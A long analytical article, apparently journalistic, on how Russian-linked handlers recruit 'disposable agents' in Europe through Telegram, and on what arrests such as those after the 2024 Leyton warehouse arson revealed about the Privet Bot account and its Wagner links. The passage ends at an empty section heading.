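# What arrested operatives can reveal about handlers they know only online

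## How operatives are recruited online and what investigators hope to learn from an arrest

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police across Europe have arrested people for arson, vandalism, spying and planned bombings who took their orders from someone they had never met. The orders came through a messaging app, often Telegram, with a promise of money. German security agencies call these people low-level agents, while the German press calls them *Wegwerf-Agenten*, disposable agents, because losing them does little harm to whoever hires them.

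The Russian intelligence services are suspected in most of these cases. They took up remote recruiting after European governments expelled many of their officers. Others recruit in much the same way. Criminal gangs in Scandinavia hire teenagers for shootings. In Russia, two children aged 13 and 14 who set fire to a helicopter at an airport in September 2024 told police that a stranger on social media had promised them 5 million roubles, according to *The Digital Frontline*, Security Outlines' analysis of Telegram's part in the war.

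After arresting an operative recruited online, investigators want to know who gave the orders, but the recruit can often give them only a username. How much more they can learn about the handler depends on what else the recruit saw, kept or passed on. If an AI system were writing the messages, there might be no person behind the username to find.

### From a job post to a paid attack

Telegram is a messaging platform with private chats and public channels, some of which have hundreds of thousands of subscribers. A new user must register with a phone number, but other people see only a username, or handle, as Urbancik explains in *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, an article for Euronews. The owner of an account can choose any handle, let colleagues write under it, or run ten accounts at once. Investigators who have a handle therefore need further evidence to link the account to a person.

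Some recruiters make first contact by advertising. The pro-Russian channel Grey Zone, for example, promoted an account called Privet Bot to its readers. Others respond to people looking for work. In July 2025 a 17-year-old in Ukraine posted in two Telegram channels that he wanted a remote job, and a recruiter wrote to him less than 30 minutes later. The Ukrainian cyber expert Kostyiantin Korsun told Urbancik that Russian services also monitor pro-Russian channels, build profiles of the people who follow and "like" them, and then approach the promising ones. Telegram disputes part of this, saying that only a channel's operators can identify its subscribers.

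The conversation then goes private, and may later move to an app such as Signal or Wire. The recruiter now wants to know who the candidate is. Journalists from Delfi, OCCRP, ZDF and two other outlets tested this by inventing a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian, "Valeri Ivanov", and putting him in touch with a recruiter on Telegram. They supplied a false name, birth details, a location and a photo of an identity document. The recruiter offered Valeri $10,000 to burn Ukrainian military vehicles and the same sum for a murder, told him to practise with Molotov cocktails, and asked him to suggest targets. By then the recruiter had what looked like Valeri's identity document, while Valeri had only the recruiter's handle. That imbalance seems to me to matter as much as the money, because the handler could expose the recruit at any time and the recruit could not expose the handler.

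Many first tasks are small, such as photographing a sensitive site or spraying graffiti. In September 2025 Dutch authorities arrested 17-year-olds whom a Telegram contact had told to walk past Europol, Eurojust and several embassies in The Hague with a device that maps Wi-Fi networks. Recruits who complete their first tasks are given harder ones, though some recruiters assign harder tasks from the start. The 17-year-old job-seeker's first assignment was to set fire to a van belonging to a conscription centre. His second was to plant a bomb in another van in the city of Rivne, where the authorities detained him.

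A handler in another country cannot see whether anyone did the job, so the recruit sends a photo or video as proof. The recruit is paid afterwards, if at all. According to the journalist Flade (2026), in *Die Justiz und die „Wegwerf-Agenten“*, payment is mostly in cryptocurrency, which is digital money that changes hands without a bank. With Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies, a public record lists every payment from one address to another. An address is a long string of letters and digits. A wallet is the software that controls an address, though people often use the word for the address itself. The record contains no names, so a recruit paid this way learns at most which address the money came from.

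Software can already do some of the recruiter's work. In March 2024, Ukrainian counterintelligence prevented an attack on a military recruitment centre in Kharkiv. The would-be attacker had received his instructions, pictures and the offer of a reward from a Telegram bot, an automated account. Most people whom recruiters contact never carry anything out, according to Security Outlines, so automating the first approach saves recruiters a good deal of effort.

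### Who is in the chain

In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service wants a row of delivery vans burned. The service is the principal, the party on whose behalf the others act. The handler, a man working for the service, writes to a jobless 20-year-old, Marek, from an account with the handle "North22". Marek, the recruit, asks his friend Jonas to drive, which makes Jonas a co-recruit. A middleman, who lives in Marek's city and also answers to the service, meets Marek in a car park and gives him a bag of materials.

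When police arrest Marek, he can name Jonas and tell them where Jonas lives. He can also describe the man in the car park, and a camera there may have filmed the man. He can give police North22's messages, a wallet address and whatever North22 chose to say about himself. But Marek does not know whether North22 is one person or three, and he is guessing if he tells police that he was working for the Russians.

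Real recruitment chains are less neat. In the case Flade describes, German prosecutors alleged that a middleman for a Russian state body, based in occupied Mariupol, hired a Ukrainian named Yevhen B. in March 2025. Yevhen B. then turned to an acquaintance, Daniil B., and with a third man, Vladyslav T., they had two parcels of car parts and active GPS trackers sent from Cologne to Ukraine. Prosecutors believed this was a rehearsal for sending incendiary parcels. In August 2026 the Stuttgart Higher Regional Court sentenced Yevhen B. to one year and three months, finding that he had knowingly worked for the middleman. It acquitted the other two, who had received no money and apparently did not know the supposed clients. The court saw no proof that they knew a Russian state body was involved. If police had caught only those two, questioning them would probably have led no further than Yevhen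 B.

### What an arrest gives investigators

Investigators learn most directly from a recruit's testimony. He can explain how he was first contacted, what the handler promised, who else took part and what was supposed to happen next. Under section 87 of the German Criminal Code, which covers agents preparing sabotage, a court may waive punishment for someone who gives up voluntarily and tells the authorities what he knows in time to prevent planned attacks. A recruit can do this without knowing who his handler is. But suspects may keep silent or adjust their accounts to look less guilty, and even an honest one can report only what he saw and read.

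An arrested operative's phone can preserve details he has forgotten. If he has not deleted them, it may hold his messages with the handler, including their times, the handler's username, a wallet address and the photos he sent as proof. The phone is especially important because the platform may not supply the messages. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, says the company gives the authorities criminal suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) under a valid court order, but never private messages.

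Physical traces can also help investigators. Buying the GPS trackers in the Cologne parcels and taking the parcels to a counter are steps that can each leave a receipt, a fingerprint or a few seconds of film. This kind of evidence and a recruit's own acquaintances lead mainly to people who took part in person. An arrest therefore tends to identify co-recruits and local middlemen more readily than the handler, because someone in custody may know their faces and addresses, while the handler has taken part only through written messages.

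Attribution, or establishing who is behind an account or an attack, can remain unfinished even after a conviction. In December 2024 vandals in three German states filled car exhaust pipes with construction foam and left stickers urging people to be "greener", apparently to frame climate activists shortly before a federal election. North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency thought Russian direction likely, because of the timing and because damage to the Green party would suit Moscow (Verfassungsschutz NRW, *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen 2025*). But anyone else who disliked the Greens would have had the same motive. A court convicted members of the group in October 2026, and n-tv's *Mutmaßliche "Wegwerf-Agenten" verurteilt* (2026) reported that much evidence suggested a client in Russia but that nobody had proved it. The agency says more generally that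 online contact and digital payment leave the client's identity so vague that a final attribution to Russia is often difficult or impossible.

### The older pattern and the case of Dieter S.

Investigators used to learn more from an arrested agent because an intelligence officer, often posing as a diplomat, would meet the agent in person. An agent who confessed could describe the officer, identify him from photographs, and explain where they met and what signal they used to arrange a meeting. Counterintelligence officers could then compare the description with embassy staff or watch the meeting place. In some cases the recipient was obvious. Verfassungsschutz NRW describes a 54-year-old man, the subject of a May 2024 judgment in Düsseldorf, who passed restricted German army documents to the Russian consulate general in Bonn.

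The case of Dieter S., a German-Russian dual national tried in Munich from May 2025, falls between the two patterns. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported when the trial opened that the case had been called a textbook illustration of Russia's use of casual, cheap recruits. His tasks fit that description, as does his background as a builder of trade-fair stands who fell on hard times in the pandemic, but he had known his handler for years.

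*Indictment Filed on Suspicion of Engaging in Intelligence Activities, Among Others* (2024), from Germany's Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, alleges that Dieter S. fought in eastern Ukraine from 2014 in an armed unit of the "Donetsk People's Republic", a pro-Russian separatist organisation. One of the men he fought beside had ties to a Russian intelligence service. From October 2023 the two discussed sabotage in Germany to weaken its military support for Ukraine. Dieter S. said he was willing to carry out arson and bomb attacks and to sabotage railway lines. He scouted US military facilities, a loading station and a tool manufacturer in Bavaria, filmed military transports, and sent the results to the man. By March 2024, two acquaintances, Alexander J. and Alex D., were helping him.

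Federal police arrested Dieter S. and Alexander J. in Bayreuth on 17 April 2024 and searched their homes and workplaces, according to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's *Arrests on Counts of Espionage and Membership in the Foreign Terrorist Organisation* (2024). Dieter S. was an unhelpful witness whose first words after the arrest were a request to see Russian consular officials, according to a German newspaper account cited in AFP's *German-Russian jailed for six years in Munich sabotage trial* (2025). At trial the defendants said their talk of spying had been ironic joking, and Dieter S. called his time as a fighter mere "theatre", Off (2025) reported for Reuters in *German courts convict Russian spy, start trial of three other suspects*.

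The court did not believe them, and on 30 October 2025 it sentenced Dieter S. to six years in prison for spying, planning sabotage and belonging to a foreign terrorist organisation. Prosecutors had asked for eight years and eight months, and the defence had asked for an acquittal, according to The Insider's *Munich court convicts man of spying and plotting sabotage for Russia*. His helpers received suspended sentences of twelve and six months.

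A ruling from a year earlier gives an idea of how investigators managed without a confession. In *BGH AK 86/24* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) decided whether a suspect should stay in custody on the charge of belonging to the separatist organisation. The published text omits his name, but the dates of the arrest and the warrants match those of Dieter S. The evidence included a Telegram account whose username the court shortens to "D.". The account alone would have meant little, but a German television crew had filmed a fighter of the same name at the front in 2015, and the fighter's life story matched the suspect's. The suspect's wife had also called him by that name on the phone in February 2024, and it appeared on a folder of invoices on a seized laptop. Statements from a former partner, chats, and photos from the brigade's website placed him in Ukraine.

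All this tied a handle to a man police already had in custody, along with his laptop. The ruling concerns his years as a fighter and does not explain how investigators learned about his contact. But the contact had also been a fighter, and he had served in a particular unit at a particular time with people who might remember him or have photographed him. That gives investigators somewhere to look even if Dieter S. never talks. Identifying the contact would not bring him before a German court if he lives in Russia, and the prosecutors' two announcements do not name him.

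Serhiy S., a 51-year-old Ukrainian refugee in Poland, had no such history with the person who hired him. A Polish court sentenced him to eight years in February 2025 for planning arson attacks on civilian buildings in Wrocław. He denied the charges, but RFE/RL reports that he admitted agreeing to start a fire for money, reportedly $4,000. The offer came from an unknown party he communicated with online.

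## The Leyton warehouse arson and what makes an arrest a dead end

The arrest of Serhiy S. was a dead end. A dead-end arrest gives investigators evidence about the act, and often about other recruits, but does not identify the handler behind the username.

An arrest can lead to a guilty plea, half a dozen convictions and a foiled kidnapping and still be a dead end, because the term refers only to whether the arrest leads to the handler. It also describes what is publicly known at a given date. Police may know a name they have no reason to announce, and a message they can't interpret this year may make sense after another arrest next year.

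An arrest raises four separate questions: what the recruit knows, what his devices hold, whether investigators have identified the handler, and whether a court can try the handler. Marek, the invented recruit, may have a wallet address on his phone that he has forgotten, and investigators can identify a handler they cannot put on trial. In March 2025 a British jury convicted a group of Bulgarians of spying for Russia under the direction of Jan Marsalek, a fugitive from the collapsed German payments company Wirecard, as Tobin and Holden reported for Reuters. The prosecutors relied heavily on Telegram messages, along with travel and financial records, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK*. Those arrests were not dead ends, even though Marsalek did not stand trial with the others. The case also shows that a handler can work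 through Telegram and still be known by name.

Evidence from an arrest can lead police down to people the recruit hired, sideways to co-recruits on the same job, or up to the handler. Failure to identify the handler is the only thing that makes an arrest a dead end. Someone in the middle of a chain is both a recruit, paid by the person above him, and a handler who pays the people below, so police can identify one handler and still know nothing about the next one up.

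### From a handle to a state

Tracing a username to a government takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Investigators start with the handle, say "North22", and must link it to a platform account, with its phone number and connection records. One account can use several handles over time. They must then identify the person using the account, who may have registered it with a phone number in a stranger's name. Finally, they must establish which organisation that person works for and which state, if any, controls it.

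A mistake at any step undermines the conclusions that depend on it. If police find the phone that North22 used and it belongs to a man in Minsk, they still have to show that he wrote the messages, and that he wrote them for an employer rather than for himself. Even then, the employer may be hard to identify, since a name might lead only to an intermediary. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, typically keeps at least two layers of intermediaries, or "cut-outs", between itself and the agents it recruits, according to an official quoted in European Pravda's *Wagner Group recruiters shift focus to organised sabotage in Europe* (2026).

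If an organisation publicly advertises an account as its own, investigators can also connect the account to the organisation without identifying the person using it. This happened in the case of a warehouse fire in Leyton, east London.

### The fire and the people below Dylan Earl

Late on 20 March 2024, Jakeem Rose poured petrol along the front of two warehouse units in Leyton and lit it while Nii Mensah filmed. The businesses inside sent parcels to Ukraine, including equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses. A lorry driver who had been trying to sleep beside the building fought the fire with an extinguisher. Nobody was hurt, though there were flats above an office block five metres from the warehouse wall. The damage came to about £1.3 million, according to Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal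 Court, 2025).

Local officers investigated the Leyton fire at first. Ten days after it, someone set fire to a warehouse in Madrid belonging to Meest, one of the two companies hit in London. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, detectives from the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command took over when officers learned of the second fire. The shared target led to this change before police had arrested anyone.

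Police arrested Dylan Earl first, on 10 April, in the car park of a DIY store in Hinckley, Leicestershire. He was 20, lived with his parents and dealt cocaine. Earl had never met the men who lit the fire, according to messages that the Associated Press (2025) reported from the trial. Police have said little about how they reached him, only that they worked quickly to identify those involved and came to suspect that he was the plot's architect. Dealing with the arsonists only online was not enough to protect Earl from arrest when he lived in England, within easy reach of the police.

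Detectives took 56 gigabytes of data from Earl's phone, including 5,702 instant messages, 51,528 images and 3,629 videos. His Telegram messages showed that he first recruited Jake Reeves, a cleaner at Gatwick Airport, for the fire. The two had met in a Telegram group that put criminals in touch with each other, according to the BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner*. Reeves brought in Mensah, whom he knew from college. Mensah offered Earl three people and a car, and invited Rose and Ugnius Asmena to join him. Asmena found a driver, Paul English, whom he knew through his mother.

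Reeves and the plotters below him mostly relied on people they knew in person, and they left physical traces. Cameras filmed the car, which was registered to English, and recorded Mensah and Rose climbing a wall to reach the warehouses. Rose dropped a large knife with his DNA on it. Police also recovered Mensah's film of the fire, which he had streamed live to Earl, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*. Police arrested Reeves on 18 April, Mensah the next day, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August.

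Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty. The other six went on trial at the Old Bailey in June 2025, and the judge passed sentence on 24 October. Time "on licence" is time under supervision after release.

| Defendant | How he came into it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Contacted Wagner-linked accounts on Telegram | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
| Jake Reeves | Met Earl in a Telegram group | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
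| Nii Mensah | Knew Reeves from college | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Jakeem Rose | Friend of Mensah | 8 years in custody and 1 on licence for arson, plus 10 months for the knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Invited by Mensah | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Paul English | Drove the car at Asmena's request | Not guilty |
| Ashton Evans | Bought drugs from Earl | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence, for a drugs offence and for failing to report the next plot; not guilty of failing to report the Leyton fire |
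| Dmitrijus Paulauskas | Friend of Reeves | Not guilty of failing to report either plot |

Investigators can use a phone to find the people around a recruit, but the acquittals show that this does not settle what those people knew. Camera footage and phone records placed English in the car, but he told the jury he had not known what the others were going to do. Prosecutors charged Paulauskas because social media messages allegedly showed that he knew about both plots, but the jury cleared him after deliberating for nearly 22 hours.

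The phone was even more useful for revealing Earl's plans to attack Hedonism, a wine shop in Mayfair, and Hide, a nearby restaurant. Both belonged to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled Russian businessman who had driven aid to Ukraine. Someone had already filmed the premises for Earl, who was discussing explosives with his contacts and had suggested kidnapping Chichvarkin so that he could go to prison in Russia. There were 20 flats above the shop and 14 above the restaurant. Although the arrest was a dead end, Cheema-Grubb thought Earl would very likely have gone through with the attack if police had not caught him, since the Leyton fire had shown how fast such a plan could come together.

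Some of Earl's other contacts were also known only by their handles. One, "Huncho 0tf", said he had been in the British army for six years and could get information from friends in the SAS, the army's special forces. At the sentencing hearing, 18 months after Earl's arrest, the prosecutor still described him only as a person "identifying as" a serving soldier, according to the BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK*. He may have been a soldier, or a teenager showing off. An arrested operative can have unidentified contacts other than his handlers.

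### What lay above Earl

The man directing Earl used the names "Privet Bot" (*privet* is Russian for "hi") and "Lucky Strike". On 16 March, four days before the fire, Privet Bot gave Earl his first task, which was to send photos and videos of the warehouse and its owners. Earl had the warehouse burned instead. About half an hour after the fire started, he received a one-word message in Russian, "Excellent". Later Privet Bot complained that Earl had rushed ahead without approval, and said it would now be impossible to pay him.

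The messages give some impression of the handler. He wrote mostly in Russian, which Earl translated with Google. He told Earl to treat *The Americans*, a television series about Soviet spies in the United States, as a manual, and said that Earl reminded him of himself at that age. If that was true, the handler is older than Earl. But a recruiter might also say this to flatter a young man, and it does not help anyone find the handler.

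Even the number of handlers is unclear. According to Counter Terrorism Policing, "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike" were usernames of a single account. The Record's *British criminals convicted over Wagner Group-linked arson attack on London warehouse* describes one operator with two accounts. Cheema-Grubb called them two profiles or handles, and elsewhere referred to the "Wagner proxies" in the plural. The public record is therefore uncertain even at the first step, which is linking handles to accounts.

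The payment did not establish who the handler was either. Earl was supposed to get £9,000, and he told a psychiatrist that he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency for the fire. Cheema-Grubb mentioned the payment in her remarks but did not describe anyone tracing it to a sender.

### OCCRP's investigation of Privet Bot

While Earl was in custody, journalists were studying the same account, Privet Bot, which had offered $10,000 to "Valeri Ivanov", the invented Estonian. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), published that September, traced how people came to write to Privet Bot. Grey Zone, a Telegram channel associated with the Wagner mercenary group, had advertised the account to its 550,000 subscribers at least eight times in a year. The adverts also appeared on smaller Telegram channels, Facebook, the Russial social network VKontakte and the gaming platform Steam. One advert,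 from 7 July 2024, claimed to show industrial fires set by pro-Russian saboteurs in Romania, but the footage came from earlier, unrelated accidents.

When the reporter playing Valeri opened the chat, he was shown menus for his language and country. After that somebody answered him directly, and OCCRP concluded that the account was mostly not automated. On Telegram, a "bot" is any account with some automated features, which may be why some press reports, including MCAC's *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was ‘groomed’ by Russian chatbot*, called Privet Bot a chatbot.

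The recruiter was sorry to hear that Valeri worked alone, because a group could do more. He had similarly told Earl to look for friends among football hooligans and in the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, and to organise "partisan cells". This helps the handler because he gets more people from one conversation, and the recruit does the part of the hiring that leaves the most evidence.

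The reporters showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies in Germany, Estonia, Austria and Latvia. Four of the five said it closely resembled cases they had seen. A source at a German agency said that long chains of middlemen made recruitment hard to attribute, and that all three Russian secret services would be capable of it. OCCRP also wrote that Privet Bot had not been linked to any specific act of sabotage. The Leyton trial later linked the account to the arson through messages on Earl's phone. British police had held the phone since April 2024, but the messages became public only when the prosecution showed them to the jury in June 2025. Until then, outsiders could not have connected the arrest to the account.

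The handler carried on recruiting from the same account after police arrested Earl, whom he had called his "dagger in Europe". Privet Bot's new advert appeared on 7 July 2024, and the recruiter was giving Valeri instructions on 10 July, exactly three months after the arrest. In September, after the journalists sent Telegram their findings, users in several EU countries lost access to Grey Zone on the mobile and desktop apps. The Privet Bot account was defunct by October 2025, according to *Drug dealer who organized Russia-linked arson attack in UK jailed* (Edwards, 2025).

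### Silence, lies and people who act alone

An arrest can fairly be called a dead end if the recruit could not have named the handler even by cooperating fully. Earl probably could not have, though he may have known more than he told anyone. He presented himself to a probation officer as having been groomed into crime, and his barrister told the court that he had been "easy meat" for a Wagner operative. Someone making that argument would have a strong reason to name the operative if he could.

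Mensah made no comment when police interviewed him, but they already had evidence against him from cameras and Earl's phone. He could hardly have helped them with Privet Bot anyway, because he did not know at the time of the fire that he was working for Wagner.

Evans lied when he told police that he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some poor-quality drugs. He knew a good deal, including Earl's phone number, the names Earl used online, part of the warehouse's postcode and the Mayfair targets. He also threw away his phone after Earl's arrest. The Central Criminal Court treated his information as very significant, and it would have led police straight to Earl if he had come forward in time. A witness who lies like this is hiding evidence that exists, and investigators can still find it in someone else's messages, as they did here, whereas at a dead end there may be no evidence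 to find.

Someone who acts alone has no handler to identify, but a lone offender can look like a recruit who has deleted his messages. Telegram's "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the receiver can read them, and when one side deletes a message it disappears for both. Earl told Evans to delete their messages, and police never recovered much of what the two wrote. If Earl's conversation with Privet Bot had also vanished, detectives would have been left with a drug dealer who had £20,000 in cash, paid for a fire at a Ukrainian business and boasted to his friends about Wagner. He might have been a recruit or a fantasist.

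### How the court could still name Wagner

Cheema-Grubb said without qualification that Wagner had commissioned the attack. She also said that no Russian national had been "exposed to discovery or capture". Both statements can be true because the evidence of Wagner's involvement did not depend on knowing who Privet Bot was.

Most of the evidence linking Privet Bot to Wagner came through Grey Zone. The judge said the channel had been Wagner's mouthpiece since at least 2022 and noted that its adverts told readers to write to Privet Bot. Getting Wagner's own channel to send him recruits eight times would be much harder for an impostor than calling himself Wagner in a private chat, so the person behind the account very probably ran Grey Zone or had the cooperation of whoever did. Earl had joined a Telegram channel called "AP WAGNER CHAT" in June 2023 and by March 2024 was telling contacts that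 he worked for a private military company. The choice of targets was also consistent with a Wagner link. A second Meest warehouse burned in Spain, and Earl tried to find someone to burn a third in the Czech Republic.

Linking Wagner to the Russian state was easier. Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a brief mutiny in June 2023, after which the Russian leadership took direct control of the group. The prosecutor, Duncan Penny, promised the jury expert evidence on this link, according to Reuters' *6 Go on Trial Over London Arson Attack* (2025). Kevin Riehle, an intelligence lecturer at Brunel University in London, said that Russian military intelligence was likely behind the plot, acting through Wagner. His "likely" is weaker than the judge's wording, and it concerns the separate question of which part of the Russian state was using Wagner. Dominic Murphy, who heads the police command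 that ran the investigation, said he was confident that the orders came from Wagner and the Russian state.

The law does not require a handler's name either. Under section 31 of the National Security Act 2023, conduct meets the "foreign power condition" if someone carries it out for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows this, or reasonably ought to know it from what else he knows. Earl could meet both parts without Privet Bot being identified. The judge applied the condition to the arson only in Earl's case, because the prosecution accepted that Reeves and the three younger men in the car had not known the fire's purpose until afterwards. But she found that the fire had a terrorist connection, which made the offence more serious for all five. Earl's messages with Privet Bot therefore affected the sentences of the other four, who had never heard of it. She held that the law did not require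 them to have known about the terrorist connection, and compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing that it holds medicine for a gravely ill person.

No defendant had much reason to dispute that Russia was behind the fire. Earl's barrister accepted the terrorist connection and blamed a Wagner operative in mitigation, and Reeves's barrister argued only that his client had not known. Earl's guilty pleas show what he accepted about his own part, but he had learned who his employer was from Telegram, like everyone else. He also denied a separate charge of assisting a foreign intelligence service, which the judge left on file without a trial. The Russian embassy in London denied any involvement in the fire. The adverts are the best evidence of Russian involvement because they do not rely on Earl's word. They make it very hard to believe that Privet Bot had nothing to do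 with Wagner, but they are less help in establishing who chose the targets or whether an intelligence officer supervised whoever wrote the messages.

Without that kind of link, a court may have little evidence of who was behind an attack. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych burned a car in north London and set fire to the front doors of two houses, for a man he had saved in his phone as "EL Money". The car had once belonged to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, who still owned one of the houses. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the judge sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years, called him a pawn for "some unknown cause", and named no organisation or state behind EL Money.

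The BBC later linked the alias to a low-level Russian diplomat, according to KCSI, a British centre for research on intelligence. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* traced another recruitment bot to the Melodiya Intelligence Center, a unit affiliated with the GRU.

Nobody appears to have done the same for Privet Bot. 6KBW's *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes* (2025), a summary from the prosecution barristers' chambers, names Wagner as Earl's recruiter but does not name an individual. Nobody seems to have appealed against the October 2025 sentences, though an appeal might have revealed more.

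## Disposable agents and limits on what each recruit knows

When Dylan Earl was arrested, whoever ran Privet Bot lost a keen recruit in England and, as far as anyone can tell, little else. The term "disposable agent" implies, partly correctly, that these recruits cost little and know little, so an arrest does little harm to whoever hired them.

### Where the term comes from

Kevin Riehle, the Brunel University lecturer who thought Russian military intelligence was likely behind the Leyton fire, writes that it is unclear who coined the phrase "disposable agents". He first saw it applied to Russia in late 2024, according to his Moscow Times article, *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026). According to RFE/RL, Sinan Selen, then deputy head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, reportedly warned in May 2025 that Russia was increasingly using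 such agents. That September the German security services, which had preferred "low-level agents", adopted the newspapers' term for a public campaign called "Don't Become a Disposable Agent", described in The Insider's *German security services launch campaign against Russian recruitment of “disposable agents”*.

According to the BfV, disposable agents work for a foreign intelligence service without belonging to it, usually for small sums, and the service accepts the risk that they will be exposed. The terrorism expert Hans-Jakob Schindler says in Counter Extremism Project's *Tagesschau* (2026) that the recruits are "literally discarded" once the job is done or someone is arrested. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* quotes a report by researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, who write of a "gig-economy era" of sabotage and of "agents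 for a day".

Bart Schuurman, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, collected 145 cases and found that more than a third of the agents took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries (*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, 2026). These are the best data available, and they contradict both the phrase "agents for a day", which suggests that each recruit does one job, and a Euronews (2025) report that operators rarely use such people again. Schuurman's preprint was titled *Russia's disposable agents* (2025), but the published version is called *Russia's low-level agents*. His collection may overstate how common reuse is, because agents who do several jobs have more chances of getting caught. It could also understate reuse, because police may never learn about an arrested man's earlier jobs.

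Riehle wants people to drop the term. He argues that Soviet services often hired untrained people but hoped each one would develop, gave harder tasks to those who did well, and never recruited anyone intending to lose him. One of his examples is Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home. Shii became a linguist for US Army counterintelligence and did serious damage there while working for a KGB officer who dealt with him in person. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, similarly told Shields, who wrote *Russia’s “Disposable” Agents*, that Moscow now intends to reuse recruits and slowly build up their skills.

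The history is good evidence of what the KGB wanted, but weaker evidence of what a Wagner recruiter wants from a stranger recruited to commit arson. The two views are also easier to reconcile than Riehle allows, because a service can hope that a recruit will develop and still be prepared to lose him. Still, his argument shows that the people in custody may not be typical. If competent recruits move on to harder work and clumsy ones get caught, police will mostly be questioning beginners, who had the least time to learn anything.

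### Expulsions and Wagner's recruiters

The usual explanation for this kind of hiring is that Russia ran short of officers in Europe. European governments have expelled more than 600 Russian operatives since 2018, Dominika Hajdu of the think tank GLOBSEC told Daly for *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that the expulsions after February 2022 removed around half of the intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Before 2022, Russian officers themselves carried out 64% of the incidents Dragonfly attributes to Russia, but since 2024 they have carried out fewer than one in ten, Cole (2026) reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*.

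Part of that fall occurred because the total number of incidents has multiplied since 2022, which would have reduced officers' share even if they had kept up their old pace. Remote handling is also older than the expulsions. Riehle points out that Soviet services instructed agents by radio when meeting them was too dangerous, and sees Telegram as a newer way of doing the same thing.

Officers could not do the work because of expulsions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing Western officials, that recruiters from the Wagner mercenary group had taken over the hiring. These recruiters used to talk young men from rural Russia into fighting in Ukraine, and now had orders to find Europeans who were short of money and willing to commit violence. One official said the GRU "is using the talent it has got available to it", according to European Pravda. Wagner's people already had a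 large online following and knew how to write for it. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* reports that former employees of the "troll factory", the propaganda operation that Wagner's founder also ran, were useful for the same reason. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, relied more on criminals and diaspora communities, which the officials thought worked less well for hiring in bulk.

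All of this comes from unnamed officials, but Grey Zone's adverts for Privet Bot independently support it. The adverts also show the drawback of reusing an established channel, because journalists and police could read them as easily as subscribers could.

### What the ICCT and GLOBSEC data show

GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, have published the fullest public count of these operations. Their first report, *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, came out in September 2025, and ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updated it five months later. The first report's figures below come from Daly and from Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*.

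| | First report | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to July 2025 | February 2022 to February 2026 |
| Incidents | 110 | 151 |
| Perpetrators | 131 | 172 |
| With a criminal past | at least 35 | 44 |
| With pro-Kremlin views | 23 | 26 |
| Under 18 | 8 | 11 |

The researchers add an incident once it is public and the evidence lets them confidently attribute it to the Kremlin, which often happens only after an investigation has ended. Of the 41 incidents in the update, 12 had taken place since the summer of 2025. The other 29 were older incidents that had only now become public, including 20 from 2024. The count for the most recent months is therefore always too low.

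This rule also excludes many of the arrests that revealed least. If a man burns a lorry for someone he knows only by a nickname, and neither his phone nor the target points to Russia, his case will look like ordinary arson and never enter the dataset. The dataset therefore can't be used to work out what proportion of arrests are dead ends. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while the dataset has 15 incidents in Germany over four years. The two figures measure different things, since the German one includes repeated sightings of unidentified drones, as The Moscow Times (2026) reported, but the gap gives some idea of how much remains unattributed.

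Around 95% of the 172 perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. One case involved serving operatives, and nine more involved people with ties to the services. Money was the main motive, even for most of those who sympathised with the Kremlin. About half lived elsewhere, travelled to the country for the job and left straight afterwards. Most of them did this for a few hundred euros. Recruiters found people mainly on Telegram, but friends and relatives also did a lot of the recruiting.

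ICCT also found that roughly 90% acted with at least one other person, "contrary to the widespread perception of the lone 'single-use' agent". If nearly everyone worked with others, 172 people is a small number for 151 incidents. Probably some people took part in several incidents, and many incidents have no identified perpetrator.

Sources differ on how much the recruits knew. In Sahuquillo's *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (2026), Jan Paďourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, describes collaborators recruited "blindly" on social media. According to Daly, however, more than half of the perpetrators in the first ICCT report knew exactly who they were working for. The selection rule probably inflates that share, because a case is easier to attribute when the recruit tells police that he worked for Russia. A recruit can also be right that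 he worked for Russia without knowing which person was sending him messages.

### Whether an arrest costs the principal little

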